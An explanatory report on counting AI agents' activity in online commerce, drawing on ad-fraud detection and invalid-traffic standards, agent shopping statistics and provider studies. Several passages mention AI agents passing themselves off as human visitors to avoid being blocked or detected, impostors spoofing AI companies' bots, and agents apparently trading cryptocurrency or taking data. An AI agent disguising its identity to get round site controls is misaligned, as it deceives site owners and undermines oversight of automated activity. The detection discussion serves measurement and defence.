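# What ad-fraud detection teaches about measuring AI agent activity in online economies

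## How ad fraud works, and why AI agents raise the same counting problem

Ad fraud means collecting advertising money for audiences that do not exist. Web advertisers mostly pay each time an ad appears on a screen or someone clicks on it. Software can generate these views and clicks cheaply and in bulk, so advertisers need a way to tell human activity from automated activity. Over two decades, an industry has developed to do this, with detection companies, written standards, and auditors who check the detection companies' work.

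AI agents raise a similar question for the rest of online commerce. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, ordering or paying, with little step-by-step human direction. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal. During 2026 millions of consumers began using agents on websites that, like their visitor statistics, had been designed for people. Shops, advertisers and public authorities want to know how many visits agents make and how much money passes through those visits, but they face much the same difficulty as an advertiser trying to check a bill.

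### One advertisement, from page load to invoice

Suppose a carmaker wants to reach people who read the news online. When a reader opens an article, their browser fetches the page from the publisher, the company that runs the site. The page contains an empty ad slot and code that offers the slot for sale. The code contacts a supply-side platform (SSP), a company that sells slots for publishers, and the SSP auctions the slot on an exchange, an automated marketplace for advertising space.

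The auction opens with a bid request, a short message describing the slot and, as far as possible, the visitor. It may include the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser or program to a website. The "agent" in that name does not refer to AI agents. Demand-side platforms (DSPs), which buy for advertisers and their agencies, check the request against their clients' instructions and either bid or don't respond. Most DSPs exchange these messages in a common format called OpenRTB, developed by IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body. The highest bidder wins, and the browser loads that bidder's advertisement, all within a fraction of a second.

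The carmaker has now bought one impression, which is one delivery of one advertisement and the usual unit of billing. The publisher's system and the DSP both count it, and often a verification company does too. Verification companies, such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security, check on the advertiser's behalf whether the advertisement reached a real person in an acceptable place. They rely largely on tags, small pieces of code on the page or inside the advertisement that send back the data they can collect about the visitor.

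Ads are priced per thousand impressions (CPM). If the carmaker pays $4 per thousand, a million extra impressions cost it $4,000. If the DSP, the exchange and the SSP keep 35 percent between them, they earn $1,400 of that and the publisher earns $2,600. Verification companies commonly charge by volume too. The companies between the carmaker and the reader therefore earn more when the count goes up, whether or not anybody was reading. The carmaker loses money, and so do honest publishers, who have to compete with ad space that costs almost nothing to fabricate. The intermediaries aren't necessarily dishonest, and a platform known for fake audiences may eventually lose customers, but day to day they have less reason than the carmaker to investigate a doubtful impression.

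### How fake visits earn money

A bot is software that visits websites automatically. Many bots do useful work, such as indexing pages for a search engine or checking sites for malicious code. Unless something prevents it, a page's code runs the same way for a bot as for a human reader, so a bot can also trigger an ad auction and receive an advertisement.

The simplest scheme is to build a website, sell its ad slots through an exchange and send bots to load the pages. Advertisers' systems record impressions, and the site's owner collects the publisher's share. Other operators sell fake visits to publishers who want a bigger audience, or run click farms, where people are paid to click. Some click on a rival's search ads to use up its budget. According to the trade publication PPC Land, without filtration a fake impression costs almost nothing to make and earns the full rate. Estimates of the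 losses have been large from the start. In December 2014 the Association of National Advertisers and White Ops, a detection company now called HUMAN Security, studied 5.5 billion impressions and projected that bots would cost advertisers $6.3 billion worldwide in 2015. White Ops sold protection against bots, so it had an interest in a high figure.

Some of the waste happens without a fraudster. Adalytics, a firm that analyses advertising data for large brands, published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* in March 2025. The paper drew on more than seven years of records from three web crawlers built for purposes such as research and cybersecurity. Thousands of brands had paid to place ads that were shown to these crawlers. Invoices and log files from the firm's clients also suggested that DSPs and other vendors had billed them for impressions delivered to bots that openly identified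 themselves.

Cases like these are why the Media Rating Council (MRC), the US non-profit body that writes the industry's measurement standards, avoids the term "fraud", which implies an intent that an observer often cannot establish. It uses "invalid traffic" for any activity that should not be included in measurement counts, whether or not anyone meant to defraud. The MRC dates from 1963, when a committee of Congress was holding hearings on the accuracy of broadcast ratings. It also accredits measurement services after independent audits. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Media Rating Council*, it does no measurement itself. Its usefulness depends on this, because a network or exchange that reports its own numbers has a financial interest in them.

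### Detecting before the sale, filtering after it

A detection company can try to keep the carmaker's advertisement away from a bot, which the industry calls pre-bid detection, or it can let the advertisement go out and correct the count later. The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), a memorandum written in reply to Adalytics, describes how pre-bid detection works at DoubleVerify and HUMAN Security. The two companies use tags to observe visitors across many sites and compile files or databases of IP addresses, user-agent strings and device identifiers associated with bot-like behavior. They refresh these lists every few minutes or faster. When a bid request comes in, a DSP can look the visitor up and decline to bid.

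Post-serve filtration happens after an advertisement has been served. A measurement organisation (a company that counts impressions, clicks or audiences for itself or others) examines the data its tags collected and removes invalid impressions from the totals it reports.

Pre-bid detection saves the advertiser money at the outset, but a bot operator can notice when ads stop arriving and work out which disguises fail. Filtering after the ads are served reveals much less to the operator. The Media Rating Council therefore requires post-serve filtration of every digital service it accredits, while it leaves pre-bid detection optional and urges caution in using it.

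DSPs and SSPs, not detection companies, decide whether an advertisement goes out, and they choose which of the available identifiers to look up, if any. OpenRTB recommends including the IP address and user-agent string in a bid request but does not require either. When a bot is shown an advertisement, the detector may have missed the bot, or it may have caught the bot and a platform ignored the result or never requested it. Adalytics acknowledges this in its list of caveats.

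Much of the routine detection work depends on two shared lists. IAB Tech Lab publishes a list of known bots and crawlers, which software can match against user-agent strings. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that certifies companies for their anti-fraud practices, keeps a list of IP addresses belonging to data centres that are known sources of non-human traffic. The second list is useful because bots often run on rented servers, which people rarely use to browse the web. Both lists are easy to apply, but they catch only visitors that identify themselves truthfully or come from a known address.

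### What AI agents do online in late 2026

Agents now search for products, compare prices, fill in forms, book tables and pay. The most visible example is Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in the United States in September 2026. By October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says shopping is its top use. Some agents also pay other software directly. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created a foundation for x402, a method that lets a program pay for a web service as part of the request for it, without anyone having to open a web page.

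The holiday shopping season of 2026 was the first in which consumers could easily hand the whole purchase to an agent, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). It also produced two widely different growth figures:

| Source | What the company counted | Period | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Visits to US retail sites by people who clicked a link in an AI service | Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026 | Up 91% on a year earlier |
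| Forter | Orders that agents placed on its merchants' sites | 26–30 November 2026 | 197 times the 2025 peak season |

A headline about "AI shopping" could use either of two figures that describe different activities. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) gives a figure for human shoppers who took advice from a machine, while *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, gives one for machines doing the buying.

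Forter's multiple is hard to interpret because the company does not publish the number of orders behind it or their share of all orders. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that few customers buy through outside agents, though Amazon has its own reasons to play them down. Andrew Lipsman, an independent analyst whom Marketplace interviewed, also thinks most shoppers use AI to find products and then click "buy" themselves. Both views would be consistent with orders growing 197-fold from a tiny base and still being few.

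### Who wants a count, and who gains from a wrong one

Advertisers want to know whether they are paying for human attention. Around the time OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, a mid-sized advertiser stopped all its spending on the news site Salon after IAS flagged invalid traffic there. Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* attributes the flag to a surge in visits by AI assistants and agents. Salon's Justin Wohl complained that plenty of the site's readers were human and that the buyer could have withheld payment for just the doubtful impressions. Other advertisers may want to reach agents. MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* describes a service that aims to keep valid agents in an advertiser's figures and exclude invalid ones.

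Merchants want to see where their sales come from. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) reports that 132 million Americans have shopped with AI's help, but only 23 percent of merchants can see that traffic and the resulting sales.

The count affects platforms' revenue. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, and an agent that goes straight to a product may see none of the ads. Amazon blocked Muse from its store in September. Two months later, Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that the companies were negotiating over search results and advertising. Cloudflare's network serves more than a fifth of web domains. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked agents by default from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join the network. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that an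 advertisement is a sign that the site's owner meant a person to see the page.

Statisticians and regulators have a less direct interest in the question. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that agents would account for 10 to 20 percent of US online spending by 2030. A statistical agency checking such a forecast would need to know which orders agents had placed, and a retailer's sales records may not show this. A competition authority considering a dispute like the one between Amazon and Meta would need to know how much trade the dispute affects.

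Anyone counting AI agents' activity sees only signals, such as an address, a user-agent string, the timing of clicks or a payment card, and has to infer whether a person or an agent produced them. Forter found that 80 percent of agents' orders in the last week of November went through stores' ordinary pages, where agents browse and pay much as a shopper would. Digiday reports that visits from the newest AI browsers look the same as human visits in a site's logs. HUMAN Security sees tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests a week, but that figure can include only the requests it was able to link to AI.

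The incentives to miscount AI agents are more mixed than those in advertising, which mostly push in one direction. Shops may block agents that identify themselves, so an agent's maker has a reason to let it pass for a human visitor, but the same maker may also want to announce high usage. A publisher paid by the impression gains if agents' page views count as human ones. A retailer defending its own storefront may prefer agent shopping to look negligible, while companies that sell agent detection benefit if agent shopping looks enormous.

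AI agents are harder to filter than ad-fraud bots in one respect, because an agent may be acting for a real customer. A bot sent to inflate a bill has no customer behind it, so the advertiser loses nothing when a filter removes it. Agents' orders on Forter's network averaged $218 this season, and those orders were for people. Removing every machine from the count would remove those buyers too. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists agentic validity among its unsettled "grey areas". The term refers to the question of when an AI agent's exposure to an advertisement, with a human involved, should count. The council expects to complete its standards on AI in phases through early 2027.

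## Deciding what the count should include

Checking whether a count is accurate requires first deciding what belongs in it. In advertising, that decision determines who pays. Google does not charge advertisers for traffic it classes as invalid, and Sharma (2026), in *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads*, adds that the company gives credits, where it can, for invalid traffic it finds after billing. Anyone counting AI agents has to make the same kind of decision. The advertising industry's written rule is a useful place to start because writing it meant dealing with many awkward cases.

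### How the industry defines invalid traffic

Auditors apply the rule in the Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). The council defines invalid traffic as activity that fails certain quality or completeness criteria, or that for some other reason is not "legitimate traffic that should be included in measurement counts". This definition is nearly circular, and in practice the lists of examples that follow it mostly determine what auditors exclude. The council sorts the examples by how hard they are to detect. Companies can catch general invalid traffic (GIVT) with shared lists and simple checks. Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) takes advanced analysis, several corroborating signals or a human investigator.

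Under this definition a visit can be invalid although nobody meant to cheat, and it can be invalid although a person made it. Some cases show where the line falls:

| Activity | Person or software | Intent to cheat | Status under the 2020 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crawler saves copies of news pages for an archive | Software | No | Invalid |
| A browser loads a page in advance and the user never opens it | Software | No | Invalid |
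| Workers at a click farm click on ads for pay | People | Yes | Invalid |
| Malware opens pages on someone's computer | Software | Yes | Invalid, though the owner's own browsing still counts |
| Players watch ads for a reward that the app openly offers | People | No | Valid, on a separate line |

The archive's crawler does no harm, and the publisher may welcome it. But nobody sees the ads it loads, so the advertiser should not pay for them, and a measurement organisation can remove them from the count without accusing anyone. The Media Trust's *When GIVT Is Valid* (2025) makes the same point about the scanners that check ads for malicious code. The Media Trust runs such scanners and has a commercial reason to stop buyers from mistaking them for fraud, but the council's rules support its point. They encourage measurement organisations to report the crawlers a publisher has permitted as a separate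 subset of general invalid traffic, so that these visits do not reflect badly on the publisher.

Click farm workers are people, so they would pass any test of humanness. The council excludes their clicks because someone organises and directs them across many users or machines. Motive also matters in this part of the standard. A reward programme also gives people something for looking at ads, but it stays in the valid count partly because its purpose is not to manipulate the measurement. One passage of the 2020 document refers to "fraudulent traffic", but the general definition does not rely on the language of fraud.

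Validity is also narrower than quality, so an ad shown to a real person on a worthless page can still count as a valid impression. The council later updated its guidance (in 2024, according to The Media Trust) and asked detection companies to report invalid traffic for each site or app as well as for each impression. The update was prompted partly by "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to carry ads. In MediaPost's *MRC Releases Invalid Traffic Update, Includes Property-Level Reporting*, the council's Ron Pinelli explains that it wants buyers to see the invalid traffic on such sites but is "not taking a position on that yet" when it comes to their quality.

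### Why filtered traffic may not be called "human"

Under the standard, measurement organisations report up to three totals for a campaign. The gross figure includes everything, the net figure leaves out general invalid traffic, and the total net figure also leaves out sophisticated invalid traffic. The council forbids describing the total net figure as the number of human impressions.

Part of its reasoning is that filtering is incomplete. Companies must filter general invalid traffic to win accreditation, but filtering the sophisticated kind is often optional, and companies that skip it leave disguised bots in their totals. Companies that filter both kinds still make errors, which the council generally treats as material only once they reach 5 percent of reported activity. New kinds of invalid traffic also appear before anyone has a filter for them, and some visits provide too little information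 to classify.

Better filters would not remove the council's other objections. Detection companies look for signs that a visit is invalid, and the standard does not require them to confirm that a person is present. A visit with no suspicious signs might come from a person or from a bot that hides well. Some human activity is also invalid, as at the click farm, so "human" and "valid" would be different groups even if every detector worked perfectly. The council will consider other labels, but even "valid" needs its approval case by case.

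A shop can easily make the same mistake with AI agents if it subtracts the ones it recognises and calls the remainder "human shoppers", because it is treating a failure to detect an agent as proof of a person. Most orders placed by agents on Forter's network came through stores' ordinary pages, so a shop less able to detect agents could be counting many of them as human.

### Where agents strain the rule

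An assistant that shops for someone spends a real customer's money, yet it counts as invalid traffic under current practice. Azad and Waters (2026), who work at HUMAN Security, explain in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* how the company applies the existing categories. It flags declared agents, which identify themselves to the site, as general invalid traffic, and says it does this for every major provider. It flags undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic. A shopping agent that identifies itself therefore falls into the same category as the archive's crawler, and one that hides its identity falls into the same category as fraud bots.

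This is defensible for a count of impressions. The carmaker in the earlier example paid for a chance to show its advertisement to a person, and a program loaded the page instead. But the 2020 standard also covers outcomes such as sales. It forbids companies to use attribution, the process of crediting a sale to the ads that came before it, for any invalid traffic. Suppose an agent loads a page with a sponsored listing for headphones and then buys them. The sale appears in the shop's accounts, but a measurement organisation that classes the agent's traffic as invalid cannot credit the sale to the listing.

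The council accepts that some categories of invalid traffic may not apply when a company collects data unrelated to advertising, such as user counts or page visits. This follows from its definition of the term, because whether activity "should be included" depends on what the count is for. The same agent visit can belong in a count of sales but not in a count of impressions. This principle applies to agents much better than the standard's lists of examples, which the council wrote with advertising in mind.

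Mixed activity on one device is harder to classify. When malware shares a computer with its owner, the standard tells measurement organisations to remove the malware's activity and try to keep the owner's. They may set rules based on the proportion of valid to invalid activity on the device, if they have evidence to support those rules. A browser with a built-in AI assistant creates a more ordinary version of this problem. Someone might read two pages, let the assistant look through the next ten, and then check out themselves. A rule that accepts or rejects the whole device will misclassify some of those pages.

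In its guidance of July 2026 the Media Rating Council lists agentic validity as a "grey area" but offers no test of when a human counts as involved, and its definitions make one difficult to infer. They describe agentic AI as acting without human intervention, yet under the same heading they place copilots, which assist a person rather than replace one. Several situations could plausibly qualify:

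- A person watches the screen while the agent scrolls past an advertisement.
- The agent reads the advertisement alone and repeats its main claim in a summary, which the person reads.
- The person gives an instruction at night and finds the order confirmed in the morning, having seen nothing in between.

An advertiser might reasonably pay for the first of these, and perhaps pay something for the second. In the third, the advertisement may have influenced the purchase without reaching a person.

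Another grey area on the council's list is the damage that AI crawlers can do to a publisher's record. If a news site has 100,000 page views from humans and 5,000 from crawlers, just under 5 percent of its traffic is invalid. If AI crawlers then load another 30,000 pages, the invalid share rises to 26 percent, even though the site has lost no human readers. A buyer who uses the property-level reports to avoid sites above a certain threshold may then drop the site. Salon lost an advertiser this way after IAS flagged a surge in agent traffic.

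New rules are some way off, and a post of 10 November pushed back the dates in the July guidance. The Media Rating Council now plans to publish the first phase of its draft for public comment in the first quarter of 2027 and the second by the middle of that year, according to *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026). The council gave no reason for the change. The draft's topics include "Invalid traffic and validity". In 2020 the council gave companies it had already accredited a year to adapt. If it does so again, rules on agents may not bind all of those companies until 2028.

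### What publishers, advertisers and verification companies want

Publishers want to be paid for agents' visits. Publir's *When Ad Exchanges Start Calling Agentic Traffic 'Invalid'* makes their case with the example of an agent that reads three product pages for a shopper and checks a price against a competitor's. The publisher's page was useful, but the publisher gets nothing or has to return money it had already received. Publir proposes a separate category for agents, with its own rules for billing and for crediting sales. The article wrongly describes the existing standards as a choice between human and bot, when they also exclude human traffic from click farms. It also says that no standards body had begun to reconsider the definitions, which is no longer true. Neither point affects its complaint about lost revenue.

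If publishers were paid as much for an agent's visit as for a person's, however, a publisher could make money by sending agents to its own pages. These agents would be doing what their principal asked, so a rule that accepted any agent acting for someone would accept them. The rule would have to require that the principal be a customer independent of the publisher, but a website usually cannot tell who the principal is.

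Publishers also want a share of the credit when an AI system uses their work to recommend a product. In November the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online advertising industry's trade association, published a framework that sets out who may claim a role in a sale and what evidence each claim needs. Caroline Giegerich, who led the work, told Digiday in August that the hardest thing for the IAB's members to agree on was "everything" (*The IAB is developing a framework to tackle AI advertising measurement*). Under the framework, a magazine whose review informed an AI system's answer may have a contributory claim even if the shopper never opened the review. Such a claim is hard to prove, however. *IAB blueprint highlights gaps in measuring AI's sales impact* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Jaime Schultheis of the data company Bombora as saying that publishers "are feeding the answers but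 they don't have the receipts."

Some publishers are more concerned with AI companies' scraping bots, which copy articles in bulk, than with shopping agents. *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 300 publishing executives brought Washington a bill that would make such bots identify themselves. Publishers need to be able to recognise automated reading before they can charge for it.

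Advertisers mostly want to pay for human attention, and they save money when doubtful visits aren't billed. Barrett Media's *If AI Is Part of the Audience, How Should It Be Counted?* considers commentator Nick Cicero's proposal for a third category, "agentic reach", beside human engagement and fraudulent traffic. The columnist gives the proposal qualified support, arguing that an agent's exposure should not count as much as a person's because no one knows whether the agent's user saw the ad's main points. It might count as a percentage of a human exposure, set by a rigorous study of a very large number of AI summaries. If the study found that 30 in 100 summaries passed on an ad's message, 1,000 agent exposures would count as 300. The columnist writes for broadcasters, who compete with websites for advertising money, and urges them to join the Media Rating Council and vote against loose digital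 standards.

Many advertisers sell things that agents buy, so an advertiser that refuses to pay for agents' page views may still want to know whether agents choose its products. Giegerich describes a disagreement over whether advertising to an agent is an interesting test or a form of deception.

Mark Zagorski of DoubleVerify, a verification company, has argued for a category of "trusted agents". In AdExchanger's *Advertising’s Next Audience Isn’t Human*, he describes agents that act for consumers as a legitimate audience with strong intent to buy, though he accepts that most of the bot traffic advertisers avoid is still a problem. He wants agents to identify themselves, independent companies to verify them, and the industry to adopt new or separate definitions for measuring them. DoubleVerify already sells such a service and would be well placed to do the verifying.

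HUMAN Security has so far kept agents within the existing categories of invalid traffic. It also sells AgenticTrust, which monitors what agents do on a client's website, including creating accounts and making purchases. The company therefore excludes an agent from the advertising count but tracks the same agent as a possible customer in the shop. These treatments are compatible because one product protects advertisers from invalid charges and the other helps shops decide whom to serve.

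The council could accommodate part of each position by asking measurement organisations to report agents with a human involved separately. It already wants this for viewers in reward programmes, who stay in the valid total, and for permitted crawlers, which stay in the invalid one. Researchers and merchants would then have the figure they need whichever total included these agents. The choice of total would still matter a great deal to publishers and advertisers, because advertisers pay for valid impressions.

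### One pair of shoes, counted six ways

After deciding which agents to include, we still have to decide what to count. Suppose someone asks an assistant to buy running shoes for less than $130. The assistant starts four instances, or copies of the agent that work at the same time. One reads 14 pages of reviews on a magazine's website. Two more browse shops, viewing 11 and 9 pages. The fourth reads 6 pages about sizes, delivery and returns, then pays $120 for a pair.

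| Unit | Count | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 1 | How many people or organisations use agents? |
| Task | 1 | How often do they hand a job to an agent? |
| Instance | 4 | How many copies of agent software are at work? |
| Page view | 40 | How much traffic do agents send to websites? |
| Purchase | 1 | How many orders do agents place? |
| Dollar value | $120 | How much spending passes through agents? |

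All six counts are correct, but they give very different impressions of how important agents are. Imagine 100 people who each buy a $120 pair of shoes. Ninety-five shop for themselves and view 8 pages each, or 760 in total. The other five use an assistant like the one above, and their agents view 200 pages in total. Agents then account for 5 percent of buyers, orders and spending, but 21 percent of page views. A newspaper could accurately report that agents make up a fifth of shoe-shopping traffic, and readers could wrongly conclude that agents buy a fifth of the shoes.

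Published figures already differ in what they count. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare says websites pay for AI agents*, reports that Meta's Muse made 72 percent of agent requests. A request is a call to a server for a page or other data, so the figure suits Cloudflare's argument about the costs that agents impose on websites. But Muse may not have 72 percent of agent users or of their spending, because an agent that requests twice as many pages to do the same job will have a larger share of requests without having more customers.

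Instances and page views also change when an agent's maker alters the software. If the next version of the assistant splits the job among eight instances, the number of instances doubles, but the person still buys one pair of shoes. If the shops start to offer agents a product feed, a single file with all their prices, page views may fall almost to nothing. Purchases and dollars change less from one version to the next, so they are better for following a trend over several years. However, they miss every task that ends without a sale, even though the site also pays to serve the pages loaded for those tasks. They also need a rule about returns, since a shopper who sends back a $120 pair of shoes ends up spending nothing.

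Principals are the natural unit for measuring how many people have adopted agents, but they are hard to count from outside. A person who asks for shoes, a restaurant table and a train ticket over a month is one principal with three tasks. Two assistants working for that person could look like two customers. A company that runs 1,000 purchasing agents is also one principal, but a survey of consumers would miss it.

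Different parties have reason to prefer different units. At two ads per page, the magazine's 14 pages would produce 28 impressions. At the earlier price of $4 per thousand, advertisers would pay about 11 cents for these, and the magazine would receive about 7 cents after intermediaries took their 35 percent. The same pages may have determined where $120 was spent, which helps explain why publishers want credit for the sale as well as payment for the visits. Another possible unit is each use of a publisher's reporting by an AI assistant. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *IAB drafts AI advertising measurement framework as agents replace human clicks*, notes that Apple is reportedly considering paying publishers each time Siri uses their reporting, and that someone would have to count and verify each use.

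The validity rules affect only some rows of the table. Under the existing standard, a measurement organisation that recognised the four instances would remove the ad impressions on their 40 pages from an advertiser's total. The order and the $120 would stay in the shop's accounts, and a statistical agency measuring retail trade would have no reason to exclude them. An estimate of how much people shop with agents should include all of this activity, including the pages that led to no sale.

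The purchase rows also depend on how much of the job the person delegates. The IAB's framework labels each sale Human-Owned, AI-Assisted or AI-Executed, according to whether a person or an AI system prompted the interest, chose the product and completed the purchase. It deliberately assigns no percentages of credit (Rijo, 2026, *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns*). The running shoes would presumably be AI-Executed, since the agent both chose them and paid. If the person had asked for a recommendation, opened the shop's website and bought the same pair there, the sale would be AI-Assisted, and a count of agents' orders would record neither the purchase nor the $120. The shop might not notice the assistant's part at all. In data from the analytics company Similarweb that the IAB cites, people who have received an AI assistant's recommendation are 2.5 times as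 likely to visit the brand's website within a week, but only 8.8 percent of those visits come through a link from the AI service, while 55.9 percent are credited to search.

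## Choosing where to observe agent activity

The assistant that bought the running shoes left records with several organisations, each of which recorded a different part of the purchase. Anyone counting agents has to start from one organisation's records, and that choice limits which of the six counts they can make.

| Where the record is | What it holds about the $120 shoes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
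| The magazine and the shops | Each site's share of the 40 page views, and one order | Pages on other sites, and often any sign that the visitor was an agent |
| The network carrying the traffic | Requests to those sites that use the network | Sites on other networks |
| The AI provider | The shopper's instruction and what the four instances did | Whether the shoes arrived, or went back |
| The card network | A $120 payment to a shop | The 40 page views, and usually who or what placed the order |
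| A marketplace, had the agent bought there | The customer's account, searches and past orders | Everything outside the marketplace |
| A survey | Whatever the shopper remembers and reports | Page views, instances and forgotten tasks |

### The visited website

A website can log every request it receives, and code on its pages can send back more detail, as advertising tags do. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) pools such data from the company's clients, whose sites produced more than a quadrillion interactions in 2025. Traffic from AI systems of all kinds grew 187 percent between January and December. Traffic from agents, including browsers with an agent built in, grew 7,851 percent from the previous year. Fortune (2026) repeated the agent figure in July.

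Growth of 7,851 percent means that traffic multiplied by almost 80, but the rate is the same whether a site went from 1 agent visit a month to 80 or from 1,000 to 80,000. If the site gets a million visits a month, agents make up less than 0.01 percent of them in the first case and 8 percent in the second. HUMAN itself cautions that agent traffic in 2024 was very low. Its other percentages allow a rough reconstruction of the volumes, with all AI-driven traffic in January 2025 set to 100:

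| Type of AI-driven traffic | January 2025 | December 2025 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers, which copy pages in bulk to build models | 90 | 212 | 122 |
| Scrapers, which fetch current information for AI products | 10 | 69 | 59 |
| Agents and agentic browsers | Close to 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 287 | 187 |

Agents grew fastest but supplied less than 3 percent of the increase. They made up 1.7 percent of AI-driven traffic in December. Crawlers and scrapers accounted for 99.4 percent over the full year, leaving 0.6 percent for agents.

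Even HUMAN's chief executive has been unclear about which total the agent percentage refers to. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, he says that about 2 percent of the online traffic HUMAN observes came from agents and that about half of all traffic is no longer human. Even if every automated visit in that half came from an AI system, and agents made 1.7 percent of those visits, they would account for less than 0.9 percent of all traffic. He may have been referring to later months, but more likely he meant 2 percent of AI-driven traffic, which is a much smaller amount.

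Page shares can also understate how often agents buy. HUMAN found 77 percent of agents' activity on product and search pages and only 2.3 percent on checkout pages. But if one of the 40 pages in the running-shoes example was the checkout page, its share would be only 2.5 percent, even though that agent finished its job.

HUMAN sorts traffic by behaviour, technical characteristics and declared identity. An agent that passes for a person isn't counted as an agent, while impostors can inflate the count. The company's researchers found that a significant portion of requests claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from outside those companies' infrastructure, which makes the figures for individual AI companies uncertain. HUMAN's text attributes about 69 percent of AI-driven traffic to OpenAI, which matches the sum of the shares for OpenAI's individual bots, but a chart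 in the same document shows 61.9 percent. Signed identities for agents would expose impostors but not agents that don't identify themselves.

The sample also depends on who hires HUMAN. Retail, media and travel sites received more than 95 percent of the AI-driven traffic it saw, and some of that concentration may reflect its client list.

One company's agent counts can differ widely because its products observe activity in different places. HUMAN's advertising products detect tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests a week, while Azad and Waters estimate that its AgenticTrust product observes hundreds of thousands of agent requests a day on clients' own sites, or perhaps a few million a week. The first figure includes requests from crawlers, and a page with several ad slots can trigger several bid requests. Azad and Waters say advertisers should expect such differences because agents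 often summarise or compare products without the clicks and purchases that a site would notice.

### The network carrying the traffic

A network company handles requests for many unrelated sites, so it can see the same agent read reviews on a magazine's site and then visit an online shop. The magazine and the shop can each see only the visit to their own site. Cloudflare, whose network serves more than a fifth of web domains, is the largest public source of figures collected across sites in this way. Its Radar service also publishes data on crawlers.

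Cloudflare's figure that Meta's Muse made 72 percent of agent requests covers only requests that crossed its network and that it recognised as coming from agents. The total therefore excludes agents that look like ordinary browsers. Cloudflare's fifth of domains may also account for much more or much less than a fifth of agents' activity, depending on whether it includes the sites that agents favour.

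Cloudflare sells tools for managing agents, and it controls both the data and some of the behaviour it measures. In September it began blocking agents by default on pages with ads on new domains, so some agents now get an error page instead of an article. A blocked agent may give up or retry several times, so the number of requests that autumn could change because of the block even if the number of people using agents stayed the same.

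### The AI provider

The company that runs an agent can follow it from one website to the next and usually knows the instruction that started the job. It also holds the user's account, so it is the natural place to count principals. For example, Meta reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada, roughly one person in forty, had set up Muse by October. That figure includes people who opened an account and never asked for anything again.

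Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls randomly sampled from the company's public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. A tool call is a single action a model requests, such as running a program or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible.

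Retail's share is far larger in HUMAN's data, at 46.6 percent of agent traffic. Both figures could be right. HUMAN has shops as clients, so it can observe shopping agents' page views. A programmer's agent mostly edits files and runs tests, and those actions never reach a shop's website.

The sampling method also overrepresents work that takes many steps. If one customer's agent fixes a program with 95 tool calls and another's books a restaurant with 5, programming makes up 95 percent of the calls, although each customer assigned one task. Anthropic acknowledges this bias. It also cannot reliably group the requests a customer's software makes into sessions, so if the running-shoes assistant worked through the API, its four instances might look like the agents of four unrelated customers or like one long job.

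Anthropic also cannot tell what happened after a call. Some agents appeared to be trading cryptocurrency for profit, but the company could not determine whether the trades went through. It suspects that many apparent thefts of data were tests. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the activity, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying records by hand.

A provider can observe more agent activity when it also makes the product. Anthropic can follow sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, from start to finish and time each turn, the stretch of work before the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. A later Anthropic study analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. These measurements have clear units,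 but they cover only one company's product.

The best place to observe agent activity is inside a provider's own company, where the employer is also the provider. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents' working hours at the company outnumbered employees' by 6 to 1. This adds hours to the list of units, but they are an awkward measure because a faster model could do the same work in fewer hours, making agents appear less important.

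### Payments, marketplace accounts and surveys

Payment records measure money directly, which traffic logs do not. A card network records the shop, the amount and the time, but it cannot see the 39 pages before the payment or any task that ended without one. If the agent enters the shopper's usual card number on the shop's usual form, the payment looks like any other online order. Forter, which screens orders as shops receive them, has other signals. A card network without those signals would have to rely on agents using a payment credential made for agents. Its count would then rise as agents switched from ordinary card numbers to that credential, even if they spent no more than before.

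A marketplace has more data on its customers than a card network does. According to HUMAN, 8.8 percent of agent activity was on account pages and another 5 percent on login steps, which means many agents work inside customers' accounts. Amazon could compare an account's recent searches with years of earlier ones to judge whether a person still seems to be typing. But only Amazon has that data, and outsiders have just its chief executive's remark, made without a figure, that few customers buy through outside agents. People may also share an account or have accounts at several marketplaces.

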